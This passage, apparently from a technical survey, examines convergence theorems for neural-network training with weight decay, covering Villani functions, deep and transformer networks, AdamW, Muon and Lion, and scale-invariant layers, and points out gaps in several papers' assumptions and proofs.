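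The theorem guarantees that training reaches this region from a distant start under two more conditions. The neurons' directions must move slowly compared with their masses, and the starting neurons must leave no large gaps in Θ. In a d-dimensional space, m random neurons leave gaps of about m^(−1/d), so gaps of 0.1 in 20 dimensions require around 10²⁰ neurons. Chizat shows that this exponential dependence on d is unavoidable under his assumptions, because the problem includes minimising an arbitrary smooth function on Θ. He also notes that no one knows how to check non-degeneracy for a neural network in advance, so the global bounds are "not useful" there, though the local analysis matches his experiments.

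Boursier and colleagues proved that training ReLU networks from small starting weights can fail. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires neurons smoother than ReLUs. The theorem also requires the directions to move more slowly the smaller the initial masses are, whereas in ordinary training tiny neurons turn long before they grow.

### Villani functions and networks of any width

Two further theorems apply to SGD on a network of any finite width p with any training data. *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets* (Gopalani and Mukherjee, 2022) covers the squared error, and *Global Convergence of SGD For Logistic Loss on Two Layer Neural Nets* (Gopalani, Jha and Mukherjee, 2023) covers the logistic loss. The network is f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), where σ is the sigmoid or tanh. Only the incoming weights W are trainable, and the penalty is (λ/2)‖W‖².

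Both proofs model SGD with step size s by gradient flow plus random noise of strength √s. This is Langevin dynamics at temperature s/2, with a stationary density proportional to exp(−2F/s). The noisy flow converges exponentially to this density if F is a Villani function, which means that

- F is infinitely differentiable;
- F(W) tends to infinity as ‖W‖ does;
- exp(−2F/s) has a finite integral for every s > 0;
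- ‖∇F‖²/s − ΔF tends to infinity as ‖W‖ does, for every s > 0, where ΔF is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²F/∂W².

The last condition ensures that F is steep enough far from the origin to bring the weights back despite the noise. It implies that the stationary density satisfies a Poincaré inequality, which is weaker than a log-Sobolev inequality and gives a convergence rate r_s > 0.

The penalty alone is a Villani function, because its squared gradient is λ²‖W‖² while its second derivatives are constant. Suppose the inputs have norm at most b, and let M bound |σ′|. For the squared error, Gopalani and Mukherjee showed that ‖∇F‖² is at least (λ² − 2λM²b²‖a‖²)‖W‖², minus a term of order ‖W‖, and that ΔF grows at most linearly. F is therefore a Villani function whenever

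λ > 2M²b²‖a‖².

For the logistic loss, the threshold is a quarter of this. If b‖a‖ = 1, the threshold for the squared error is 0.125 with sigmoid neurons, where M = ¼, and 2 with tanh neurons, where M = 1.

Given a time horizon T and an accuracy ε, both theorems then use T/s steps of SGD with a step size s of order ε, where the constant depends on T. In the squared-error theorem, the expected value of F ends within ε of its infimum if the starting distribution is within (ε/2C)exp(r_sT) of the stationary one, where C depends on s and F. For the logistic loss, Gopalani and colleagues also show that, for more general starting distributions, the final gap is at most ε + CD·exp(−r_sT), where D is the distance between the starting and stationary distributions.

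### How much penalty the theorems need

A penalty above the threshold prevents the network from fitting most data under the squared error. At any stationary point, λW equals the average over the examples of the error times the gradient of the output, so ‖W‖ is at most Mb‖a‖/λ times the mean absolute error. The network's outputs therefore differ from those at W = 0 by at most M²b²‖a‖²/λ times the mean absolute error, and above the threshold this factor is less than half. So even the global minimiser has a mean absolute error at least two thirds as large as that of the network with W = 0, which gives the same output for every input. With sigmoid neurons, b = ‖a‖ = 1 and λ = 0.125, the Hessian of F has no negative eigenvalue wherever the mean absolute error is below about 1.3, so the optimisation problem is also not very hard.

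Gopalani and Mukherjee report that, in their experiments, penalties above the threshold increased the test loss only mildly compared with much weaker ones. One of their two comparisons is not very demanding, because the target sin(π‖x‖²/20), for 20 inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, has a standard deviation of only about 0.1, while that of the label noise is 0.5. A strong penalty does less harm in classification, where only the sign of the output matters. Gopalani and colleagues found networks with high accuracy at penalties near the threshold for the logistic loss.

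The threshold on λ is unnecessary for sigmoid and tanh neurons. These activations are bounded, so the network's output and the gradient of its unpenalised loss are bounded. ‖∇F‖ is then at least λ‖W‖ minus a constant, and ΔF is bounded, so the fourth condition holds for every λ > 0. The threshold comes from an estimate that also covers SoftPlus, a smooth, unbounded version of ReLU. For SoftPlus with the squared error, Gopalani and Mukherjee proved convergence only for the continuous-time model of SGD.

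### The hidden constants

A small λ is therefore allowed, but the constants can then make the guarantee very weak. Since s/2 acts as a temperature, r_s can shrink like exp(−2h/s) when F has a barrier of height h. For h = 0.1 and s = 0.01, this factor is 2 × 10⁻⁹. Higher accuracy requires a smaller step, which reduces r_s further.

The starting condition also becomes stricter as s decreases. For a Gaussian start, the distance to the stationary distribution is finite only if the variance of the weights is below s/λ, which is 0.077 for λ = 0.13 and s = 0.01. This bound goes to zero with s, so no fixed Gaussian start satisfies the condition at every accuracy.

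A longer horizon T does not necessarily help. The term exp(−r_sT) is small only if T is much larger than 1/r_s, but a longer horizon requires a smaller s, which can reduce r_s faster than T grows. The theorems do not show that r_sT ever becomes large, so the claim that SGD needs order 1/ε steps depends on starting close enough to the stationary distribution. Over any fixed time, both SGD and its noisy model approach gradient flow as s → 0, and gradient flow can end in a spurious local minimum.

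## Deep networks and transformers

The known guarantees are weaker for networks with more than one hidden layer. Of the five theorems in this section, four show that the training loss becomes small, but not that the weights approach a regularised minimiser. Two of these four rest on assumptions that normally cannot hold. The fifth theorem states that noisy gradient descent approaches the minimum of a transformer's regularised objective, but its proof is invalid.

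### A wide first layer and linear last layers

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, studied networks with several non-linear layers followed by at least two linear ones. Gradient descent minimises F = ½‖f(w) − Y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖², where Y contains a 1 for the correct class of each example and a 0 for every other class. The theorem assumes that

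- the first hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and the widths never increase from the second layer onwards;
- the activation is smooth and its slope lies between some γ > 0 and 1, as in a smoothed ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs;
- the starting weights are small in the second layer and large in the others.

The required starting weights can be very large. With γ = 0.1, five layers and 100 examples, a product of five smallest singular values must be at least about 10,000, even if the second layer starts close to zero. If the five values are equal, each must be at least about 6.

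Training has two phases. At first the weights stay in a ball of radius r around the start w₀, where the unpenalised loss satisfies a PL inequality, ‖∇L‖² ≥ (α/2)L. Jacot and colleagues show that F then satisfies a shifted version,

‖∇F‖² ≥ (α/4)(F − λB),

where B is close to (‖w₀‖ + r)² for small λ. F therefore falls exponentially until it is below 2λB, which takes time of order log(1/λ).

Unlike the kernel argument for very wide networks, this bound also controls the penalty. But the minimum of F is at most (λ/2)‖v‖², where v is the minimum-norm interpolator, so the value of F that the bound guarantees is at least 4(‖w₀‖ + r)²/‖v‖² times the minimum. This factor is large when the starting weights are large.

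If the steps are small enough, F never increases, so the training loss stays small from then on. The weights therefore cannot later collapse towards zero or towards too low a rank, which Laus and colleagues could not rule out for deep linear networks.

In the second phase, weight decay balances the linear layers. The difference W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ between neighbouring layers shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to λ, as u² − v² does in the two-weight model. Reducing the imbalance to ε₂ takes time of order log(1/ε₂)/λ.

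Balanced layers and a small training error together produce part of a pattern called neural collapse. In full neural collapse, the last hidden layer gives the same output for every example of a class. The class averages of these outputs are orthogonal, and each points in the same direction as the output weights for its class.

Jacot and colleagues prove that gradient descent makes the features within each class nearly equal. Since the network's outputs are almost the same for all examples of a class, the features can differ only in directions that the last weight matrix maps to nearly zero. Because the weights of the last two layers are balanced, the second-to-last layer produces almost nothing in those directions.

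Orthogonal class averages also require the condition number of the last weight matrix (here the ratio of its largest to smallest non-zero singular value) to be close to 1. In a balanced network, this number equals the condition number of the product of all the linear layers, raised to the power 1/L₂, where L₂ is the number of linear layers. Adding linear layers therefore moves it towards 1 if the condition number of the product stays bounded.

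Jacot and colleagues prove such a bound at global minimisers of F when λ is small, but the bound can be very large. It exceeds 10⁸ with 10 classes, three non-linear layers, and inputs and labels of similar scale. Guaranteeing a condition number below 2 for the last matrix then requires nearly 30 linear layers. They prove a related bound for solutions that remain stable under large learning rates. The convergence theorem establishes neither condition, since it does not show that training reaches a global minimiser and it requires small steps.

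The theorem requires extremely small steps. For a network with two non-linear and two linear layers and ‖w₀‖² = 1,000, the step size can be at most about 10⁻²⁸ε₂/‖X‖², where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the input matrix.

In experiments with ordinary learning rates, the imbalance between linear layers fell exponentially, levelled off, and fell again after a cut in the learning rate. Jacot and colleagues also found that increasing the number of linear layers from one to five in a fully connected network trained on MNIST brought the class averages in the last hidden layer closer to orthogonal.

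### Zero-loss weights as a barrier

The training theorem in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* covers residual networks of any depth, in which each block adds its output to its input. The activations must be analytic, which excludes ReLU. At least one layer must have more weights than there are target values (the number of examples times the number of outputs).

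The main condition is called dissipativity. In a large ball around the origin, wherever ‖∇L‖ exceeds a threshold ε, it requires

w·∇L(w) ≥ −ρ‖∇L(w)‖²

for some ρ below 1/(2λ). This limits how strongly the training loss can push the weights outwards. Under this condition, gradient descent with weight decay lowers F at every step for as long as ‖w‖ ≥ 2ε/λ. The factor by which F shrinks depends on the current weights and may come arbitrarily close to 1.

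The guarantee ends before training reaches a regularised minimiser. At a minimiser, ∇L = −λw, which violates dissipativity unless λ‖w‖ ≤ ε. Every minimiser in the region the theorem covers therefore has norm at most ε/λ, which is half the radius at which the guarantee ends.

A second result concerns the training loss and assumes that a set of zero-loss weights separates the starting point from the ball of radius 2ε/λ, meaning that every continuous path from one to the other crosses the set. As F falls, the weights have to move inwards. Each step has length at most proportional to η, so gradient descent cannot cross the set without landing close to it, where the training loss is of order η² and its gradient is of order η.

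These bounds hold only while the weights stay near the barrier, and the theorem gives no lower bound on how long they stay there. Reaching the barrier can take on the order of 1/(ηλ²) steps, even though very wide networks fit their data in a time that hardly depends on λ.

The separation assumption fails for almost any realistic data set. Zero loss requires N equations to hold at once, one for each target value. In a space of three weights, the single equation w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1 defines a sphere, which separates the origin from points outside it. Adding the equation w₃ = 0 leaves a circle, and a path from the origin to those points can go around it.

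In general, N independent equations in p weights define a set of dimension p − N, but a set that separates a ball in p dimensions must have dimension at least p − 1. The assumption can therefore hold only if N = 1 or the equations are degenerate. A network with one output and two training examples has N = 2, and Musat's result on zero-loss sets rules out degeneracy for smooth networks and almost every choice of targets.

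The proof in the appendix uses the separation to show that both a straight line from the origin to the outer region and a gradient step between the two regions cross the zero-loss set. It gives no argument that a separating set exists and does not discuss its dimension. The result on F does not need the separation assumption, but F can fall because the weights shrink while the training loss stays large.

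### Transformers of growing width and depth

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words, each represented by a vector. It alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which transform each token separately. *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies gradient flow with weight decay as both the number of blocks K and the number of heads per layer M grow.

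In their model each layer adds the average output of its M heads, divided by 2K, to its input. If the columns of Z are the token vectors, a typical attention head computes

VZ·softmax(ZᵀWZ),

where V and W are trainable matrices and the softmax turns each column into positive weights that sum to 1. The model has no layer normalisation. The loss is the squared error averaged over the whole data distribution instead of a finite training set.

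Gao and colleagues first compare this network with its mean-field limit, which is described by a distribution of weights at each depth. Up to any fixed training time, the two differ in their outputs and regularised objectives by at most a constant times 1/K + √(log K/M). The constant may grow exponentially with the training time.

Their convergence theorem states that, after some finite time, the unpenalised loss stays below

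ε + C₁(1/K + √(log K/M)) + C₂λ,

up to a term for the allowed failure probability. It does not say how long this takes. C₁ depends on the training time and on λ, so the required width and depth are also unknown. The theorem makes three assumptions about the infinite network:

- the distribution of weights converges to a limit as training continues;
- the weights eventually stay within a fixed ball;
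- at some depth, the limiting distribution remains spread out. For every W in a set large enough for the heads to approximate any continuous function, its support must include matrices V that surround the origin.

An alternative version makes the last assumption about the feed-forward layers. Without a penalty, the last assumption would be enough to prove that the loss is zero. At a stationary distribution, the loss gradient with respect to V is zero for every W in the set, so no head of any kind could reduce the error to first order. This is possible only if the error is zero.

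With a penalty, the assumptions contradict one another. The limit of a gradient flow is stationary, so the loss gradient with respect to V must equal −λV at every point of the support. A head's output is linear in V, so this gradient depends on W but not on V. Each W therefore has exactly one possible V, but the support assumption requires at least two, on opposite sides of the origin. The same holds for feed-forward layers, whose output is linear in their last weight matrix.

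The theorem therefore does not apply to any λ > 0. Setting λ to zero does not fix this, because Gao and colleagues need the penalty to guarantee that the flow exists for all time. They describe assumptions of this kind as hard to justify and leave a detailed verification to future work. A proof that used the spread of the weights at a finite time, instead of in the limit, might avoid the contradiction.

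Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not show that training comes close to the minimum of the regularised objective. The proof bounds this objective only by a multiple of λ, and the minimum is also at most of order λ when the model can fit the target function.

### Noise that preserves the kernel

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, proved a bound for networks of finite width whose weights may move far from where they started. They added noise to gradient flow:

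dw = −∇L(w)dt − (1/β)Λw dt + √(2/β) dB.

Here B is Brownian motion, β is the inverse temperature, and L is half the mean squared error over n examples. The diagonal matrix Λ contains the inverse variances of the Gaussian starting weights. A weight with starting variance v therefore has penalty strength λ = 1/(βv), so choosing any two of the penalty, the temperature and the starting variance determines the third.

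This choice balances decay and noise at the starting distribution, as Chen, Cao and colleagues did for infinitely wide two-layer networks. With data, the stationary density is proportional to the starting density multiplied by exp(−βL).

The proof uses a version of the second law of thermodynamics in which a measure of the distance between the current distribution and the stationary one never increases. Since the stationary distribution is a reweighted version of the starting one, events that are very unlikely at the start remain unlikely throughout training. An event with starting probability q has probability at most of order q^(c/β) at any later time, for some constant c.

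Tsipory and colleagues apply this to the event that the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK is too small. In a network of width m, they show that its starting probability is at most exp(−cm/(n log n)), up to constants that depend on the data. Later it is at most about exp(−cm/(βn log n)), which is small if m is much larger than βn. The kernel then drives the loss down at a rate of order m/n with the usual scaling of weights, while the noise, the curvature of the network and the penalty each add a bounded amount of loss. The expected loss therefore falls exponentially to a floor of order

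- β exp(−cm/(βn log n)) + n/β for one hidden layer;
- β exp(−cm/(βn log n)) + n²/β for a fixed larger number of hidden layers.

This proof gives a convergence rate that does not decrease exponentially as the temperature falls, unlike a proof based on the log-Sobolev constant. It assumes sufficiently distinct inputs and smooth activations, such as tanh, that are bounded in the last hidden layer.

To reach a fixed loss on n training examples, a network with one hidden layer needs β of order n and width m of order n². Deeper networks need β of order n² and m of order n³, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 examples and a target loss of 0.1, the required width is about 10⁷ neurons for the shallow network and 10¹⁰ per layer for the deep one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Existing proofs for noiseless training without a penalty need widths of only n^(5/3) for one hidden layer and n² for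 deeper networks.

Tsipory and colleagues argue that β must grow at least in proportion to n, whatever the proof technique. An earlier result for the same kind of training shows that the expected difference between the loss on new data and the training loss is at most about √(βL₀/(2n)), where L₀ is the average starting loss. If the labels are random signs, no predictor has a loss below ½ on new data. With L₀ = 1 and β = n/100, the difference is at most about 0.07, so the expected training loss cannot fall below about 0.43. A guarantee of low training loss for arbitrary labels therefore needs a larger β.

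The theorem bounds L but gives little information about F, and L can be small even when the weights are very far from the regularised minimiser. As in the earlier example of a very wide ReLU network, the penalty can outweigh any gain in fit. For one hidden layer of tanh neurons with the usual scaling, neuron inputs of variance 1 at initialisation and labels between −1 and 1, the zero network is a global minimiser of F whenever m ≥ β², and the theorem allows such widths.

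For example, take n = 100, β = 1,000, m = 10⁷ and inputs with 10 coordinates. At the start, the penalty term of F is on average the number of weights divided by 2β, or 55,000. At zero weights, F is at most ½. Ignoring constants, the theorem guarantees a training loss of order 0.1, although the regularised minimiser outputs zero for every input. The noise keeps the weights large, so the network retains the features it needs to fit the data.

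Tsipory and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer can reach zero loss if training switches to noiseless gradient flow after a suitable time. But the switch removes the penalty as well as the noise, so training ends at an interpolator, and the theorem does not compare its norm with the minimum.

The experiments used a network with one hidden layer and β equal to 10n, 50n and 100n. The loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as the theory predicts. In the noisy runs, the output gradients turned substantially away from their starting directions, so these networks had left the kernel regime. The theorem covers only continuous time and has not yet been proved for finite steps.

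### The transformer loss as a Villani function

In *Weight-Decay Turns Transformer Loss Landscapes Villani*, Das and Dutta (2026) set out to prove that the penalised loss of a transformer is a Villani function for every λ > 0. This would extend the approach that Gopalani and his co-authors used for two-layer networks. The loss is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting the next token. From the Villani property, they derive a log-Sobolev constant of at most

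C = s/λ + p/λ²,

where p is the number of weights and s is a temperature. In their convention a large constant means slow convergence. Their convergence theorem states that noisy gradient descent with step size η comes within ε of the minimum of F after about (C/2η) log(G₀/ε) steps, where G₀ is the initial gap.

Even if this bound is correct, it is too weak to explain real training. The model in Das and Dutta's experiments, GPT-Neo-125M, has p = 1.25 × 10⁸ weights. With λ = 0.01 the constant is about 10¹², and with η = 0.0001 shrinking the gap a hundredfold takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps. The number of steps grows in proportion to p and to 1/λ². By comparison, Das and Dutta call the period after 60,000 steps the final phase of training.

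The proof does not establish this bound either. It takes C to be the largest value, over all weights, of

s/(−ΔF + ‖∇F‖²/s).

At a minimum where ΔF is positive, the gradient is zero, so the denominator is negative. Far from the origin, the Villani condition makes the denominator positive, so it must be zero somewhere in between, and the ratio has no largest value. This happens even when F is just the penalty, for which the true constant is 1/λ in their convention.

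A later step bounds the objective gap by the KL divergence from the stationary distribution, divided by the inverse temperature β. This bound fails at the stationary distribution, where the KL divergence is zero but the average gap is positive because noise keeps the weights away from the minimum. For the penalty alone, the average gap is p/(2β), where p is the number of parameters. This is 625,000 for GPT-Neo-125M with λ = 0.01 and the paper's choice β = 1/λ.

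The Villani property is also unproven. It concerns what happens as the weights tend to infinity, and the argument needs bounds on ∇L and ΔL that hold for all weights. Das and Dutta derive these bounds in their appendix from the largest weight-matrix norm reached during training, so the bounds hold only for weights of limited size.

A model with three weights shows why this matters. Let the output be z = uvw, and suppose the same input appears equally often with each of two labels, as when two different words can follow the same text. The logistic loss is then ½log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + ½log(1 + eᶻ). At u = 0 and v = w = t, its gradient is zero but its second derivative in u is t⁴/4. The quantity that should tend to infinity is

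−ΔF + ‖∇F‖²/s = −t⁴/4 − 3λ + 2λ²t²/s,

which tends to minus infinity for every s and every λ. The penalised loss of this model is therefore not a Villani function. Transformers multiply weight matrices in a similar way, so a valid proof would have to show why the same growth cannot occur there.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a token's activations to a fixed mean and variance, can stretch distances by any factor when the activations are nearly equal, because it divides by their standard deviation. The appendix, which covers the operation in one line, wrongly bounds this factor by the square root of the layer's width. Practical implementations limit the factor by adding a small constant to the variance, but with a constant of 10⁻⁵ it can still reach about 300. Without a constant, the operation is undefined when all activations are equal, and the paper's claim that F is smooth everywhere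 fails.

Das and Dutta tested the growth condition by moving the weights of GPT-Neo-125M along five random directions. With λ = 0.01, the quantity −ΔF + ‖∇F‖²/s grew roughly in proportion to ‖w‖², as they predicted. Testing random directions is unlikely to reveal a failure like the one in the three-weight model, which occurs where some weights are large and others are zero.

Their curvature estimates also fit poorly with a bounded ΔL. On Penn Treebank, a small text data set, the average estimate of ΔF rose from 174 million without a penalty to 5.8 billion with λ = 0.01. The penalty contributes only λp, or 1.25 million, so if the estimates are right, almost all of the increase came from the training loss.

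## Optimisers and normalised layers used in practice

The theorems so far concern gradient descent, SGD or noisy versions of them. Most large networks use other optimisers, such as AdamW or Muon, and contain layers that normalise their inputs or outputs. Because of how these optimisers apply weight decay, they do not minimise the regularised objective F. In a network with normalised layers, F may have no minimiser.

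### Decoupled weight decay

Adam scales the step of each weight separately. It keeps running averages m of the gradient and v of its square,

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t and v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²,

and divides m_t by √v_t, so a weight with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. There are two ways to add weight decay:

- Adam with a squared penalty uses g_t = ∇L(w_t) + λw_t and the update w_{t+1} = w_t − ηm_t/√v_t.
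- AdamW uses g_t = ∇L(w_t) and the update w_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ)w_t − ηm_t/√v_t.

With the squared penalty, λw is part of the gradient, so a point where training settles should be a stationary point of F. AdamW "decouples" the decay, meaning that Adam's scaling does not apply to it.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, asked where AdamW converges, if it converges. They assumed full gradients, β₁ ≤ β₂ < 1, and step sizes that never increase but have an infinite sum. If the weights converge, their limit is then a KKT point of the problem

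minimise L(w) subject to |wᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight.

At a KKT point, each weight either has zero gradient or is at ±1/λ, where moving it further from zero would reduce L. If L is convex, the limit minimises L within these bounds.

The reason is easiest to see for sign descent, which replaces m_t/√v_t with the sign of the gradient. Its update is

w_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ)w_t + ηλ · (−sign(∇L(w_t))/λ).

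The last bracket is the corner of the box |wᵢ| ≤ 1/λ where the linear approximation of L is lowest. Moving part of the way towards it is one step of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classical method for constrained minimisation. For smooth convex losses and suitable decreasing steps, Xie and Li prove that sign descent brings L within order 1/(λ²t) of its constrained minimum after t steps. They extend the argument to AdamW by bounding Adam's average step, but the extension gives no convergence rate.

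The loss ½(w − 3)² shows how the two kinds of decay differ. For λ = 0.25, the bound is 4, so AdamW's limit is the unpenalised minimiser, 3, whereas the minimiser of F is 3/(1 + λ) = 2.4. For λ = 1, the bound is 1, so AdamW's limit is 1, whereas the minimiser of F is 1.5.

If the bound is inactive, every interpolator inside the box is a KKT point, and the theorem does not determine which one AdamW reaches. AdamW need not reach the minimum-norm interpolator. Suppose the output is w₁ + 2w₂ and the target is 3. The gradient for w₂ is always twice that for w₁, but Adam's scaling removes this factor (ignoring a small constant that implementations add to √v). Both weights therefore receive the same Adam update, and the decay shrinks w₁ − w₂ to zero. If AdamW converges with λ = 0.01, its limit is (1, 1), with squared norm 2. The minimum-norm interpolator is (0.6, 1.2), with squared norm 1.8, and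 the minimiser of F is very close to it.

In the limit of small steps with a fixed λ, AdamW may not converge. *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (2026) gives conditions under which the weights converge to a point, and an example in which they stay bounded but never converge.

### Random batches

With random batches, AdamW can converge to the wrong point even on very simple losses. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, cycled through three linear losses, the first with a slope slightly above 2 and the other two with slopes of −1. The average slope is slightly positive, so the average loss on [−1, 1] is lowest at −1. They proved that, for every β₁ and β₂, some slopes of this kind make Adam with slowly decreasing steps converge to 1 instead. They extended the example to AdamW and Muon.

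The cause is easiest to see when β₁ = β₂ = 0. Adam then uses only the sign of each gradient, and two out of three steps increase w. If weight decay replaces the interval constraint, w settles near 1/(3λ), but the minimiser within AdamW's bounds is −1/λ.

Noise can also bring back a distorted version of the squared penalty. If gradient noise dominates v, Adam's scaling acts like a fixed diagonal matrix P with entries 1/√vᵢ. As *A Polyak-Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam* (2026) points out, the fixed point of AdamW then solves P∇L(w) + λw = 0, which is not in general a stationary point of F. Multiplying by the inverse of P shows that it is a stationary point of

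L(w) + (λ/2) Σ √vᵢ wᵢ²,

with v held fixed. Each weight thus has its own penalty strength, which is larger where the gradients are noisier.

In *On the O(√d/K^(1/4)) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ₁ Norm*, Li, Dong and Lin (2025) report an experiment that fits this description. They ran AdamW on the loss (w − 5)²/200 with noisy gradients. With λ = 0.01, the minimiser of this loss, 5, is far inside the bound of 100, but AdamW did not converge to it. Setting the average step equal to the decay gives a fixed point of about 2.2, fairly close to the minimiser of F, which is 2.5.

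Li, Dong and Lin also proved a convergence rate for AdamW with random batches, assuming a smooth loss and gradient noise of bounded variance. With d weights and K steps, the ℓ₁ norm of ∇L (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), averaged over the run, falls like √d/K^(1/4). The dependence on K is the best possible for this kind of problem.

However, this theorem allows very little decay. With the prescribed step size and the largest allowed λ, ηλK is at most 1/20, so decay shrinks the weights by at most about 5% over the whole run. The paper acknowledges that the theorem also requires a much smaller step size, and β₁ and β₂ much closer to 1, than is usual in practice.

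### Muon and Lion

Muon updates each weight matrix using a time-average of its gradients, with all non-zero singular values of the average set to 1. Lion uses the sign of an averaged gradient. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that Muon with decoupled decay minimises L subject to a bound of 1/λ on the largest singular value of each weight matrix. Lion has the same constraint as AdamW. *Lions and Muons* (2025) proves that both Muon and Lion are exact instances of a stochastic Frank–Wolfe algorithm on the sets defined by these constraints.

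Chen, Li and Liu analyse Muon without assuming that it converges. They measure closeness to a KKT point by ‖∇L‖_tr + λ⟨W, ∇L⟩, where ‖·‖_tr is the sum of the singular values. Within the bound, this quantity is zero exactly at KKT points. Its smallest expected value over T steps is of order 1/√T plus σ/√B, where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and B is the batch size. More steps do not remove the second term, and the example with three rotating slopes shows that Muon can fail to improve. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion converges to a KKT point at a rate of √d/K^(1/4). For both optimisers, the KKT point need not be a global minimiser within the bounds.

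The bounds may also have little effect at ordinary settings. A weight reaches 1/λ under AdamW only if its updates keep pushing it in the same direction. If Adam's scaled gradients were pure noise of size 1, each weight would fluctuate with standard deviation √(η/(2λ)). For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 this is 0.07, while the bound is 10. Li, Dong and Lin found that all weights stayed inside the bound when they trained ResNet-50 on two image data sets and GPT-2 on text.

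Without weight decay, the choice of optimiser still affects which solution training tends towards. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies classification with losses such as the logistic loss, assuming that the direction of the weights converges. In this setting, Adam tends towards a large margin relative to the largest weight, and Muon towards a large margin relative to the largest singular value. *Watch Your Step* (2026) shows that the kind of margin Adam tends towards depends on the learning-rate schedule. Under some schedules, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, stops changing, and Adam tends towards a large margin in a weighted squared norm that depends on the path of training.

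### Scale-invariant layers

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's inputs to a fixed mean and variance over a batch of examples, whereas layer normalisation works within each example. If a layer's outputs go directly into such a step, multiplying its weights w by any c > 0 does not change the network's function. These weights are scale-invariant: L(cw) = L(w). Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives ⟨∇L(w), w⟩ = 0, so

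⟨∇F(w), w⟩ = λ‖w‖² > 0.

F therefore has no stationary point. It has no minimiser either, because halving w leaves L unchanged and reduces the penalty. One scale-invariant layer is enough to rule out both, whatever the rest of the network. The existence argument for regularised minimisers fails because L is not continuous at w = 0. The small constant that implementations add to the variance restores a minimiser, but only at weights small enough for the constant to matter.

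Under gradient flow, the norm of w decays exactly as exp(−λt). Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w shows that the gradient of L at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w. The direction of w therefore follows gradient flow on L alone, with its speed multiplied by 1/‖w‖². The penalty changes how fast the direction moves but not its path.

With a finite step size, the norm can settle at a positive value. The gradient of L is perpendicular to w, so each step of gradient descent lengthens w slightly while the decay shortens it. Let g be the norm of the gradient at unit weight norm, so that the actual gradient has norm g/‖w‖. By Pythagoras,

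‖w_{t+1}‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w_t‖² + η²g²/‖w_t‖².

The two effects balance when 2ηλ‖w‖² ≈ η²g²/‖w‖², which gives

‖w‖⁴ ≈ ηg²/(2λ).

For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and g = 1, the equilibrium norm is about 3.2. At that norm, each step rotates w by about ηg/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ), or 0.01 radians, whatever the value of g.

Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Spherical Motion Dynamics* that SGD approaches this equilibrium. The expected squared error in ‖w‖² shrinks like (1 − 2ηλ)^t, down to a floor set by the gradient noise. They assume that g varies slowly on average and stays above a fixed positive value. The second condition rules out convergence to a stationary direction of L, where the full gradient would vanish. If g became small, ‖w‖ would shrink too, and each step would turn w further relative to the size of the gradient. The direction of w can settle only if the step size or the weight decay falls during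 training.

In an image classifier such as ResNet-50, the calculation covers most of the weights, namely those in the convolution layers that feed into batch normalisation. It does not cover the output layer or the trainable scales and offsets of the normalisation steps. In a standard transformer, normalisation acts on a running sum of the outputs of many layers, so a single weight matrix is not strictly scale-invariant, because rescaling it changes its contribution to the sum.

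### Loss spikes

Shrinking a scale-invariant layer makes the loss more sharply curved. Multiplying its weights by c divides the second derivatives with respect to them by c². Gradient descent is unstable in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, combine these two facts into a lower limit on the norm,

‖w‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2),

where ρ is the layer's largest curvature at unit weight norm. The equilibrium norm satisfies this condition only if ρ ≤ g√(2/(ηλ)), which is 200g for the values above. Stronger decay lowers this limit, so training becomes unstable more easily.

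Li, Zhou and Xu trained fully connected networks on MNIST with SGD, using η = 0.003 and λ up to 0.03. Stronger decay caused larger spikes in the training loss in networks with batch or layer normalisation, but not in networks without normalisation. The spikes occurred when a layer's norm stayed below a version of the limit that uses the curvature along the gradient. This agreement alone is weak evidence that shrinking norms cause the spikes, because comparing the norm with a limit computed from the current curvature is equivalent to checking the curvature itself. The comparison with unnormalised networks is stronger evidence.

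They also trained a 187-million-parameter transformer with AdamW on 100 billion tokens. Spikes became more frequent as the weight decay λ rose from 0 to 0.5 and 1. Removing the decay from the feed-forward layers reduced the spikes and lowered the training loss. Both nonzero values are high compared with the 0.1 used for the large language models Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, according to Heilman and Mohanty's list. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent and exact scale invariance, so it does not strictly apply to this transformer.

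### What weight decay does in experiments

Networks that reach the same low value of F can generalise differently. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 images with λ = 0.01 and initial step sizes of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25. After 250 of 500 passes over the data, they set the step size to 0.001 in every run. All three networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same F, but their test errors differed. Only runs with a large initial step size reached the best test error.

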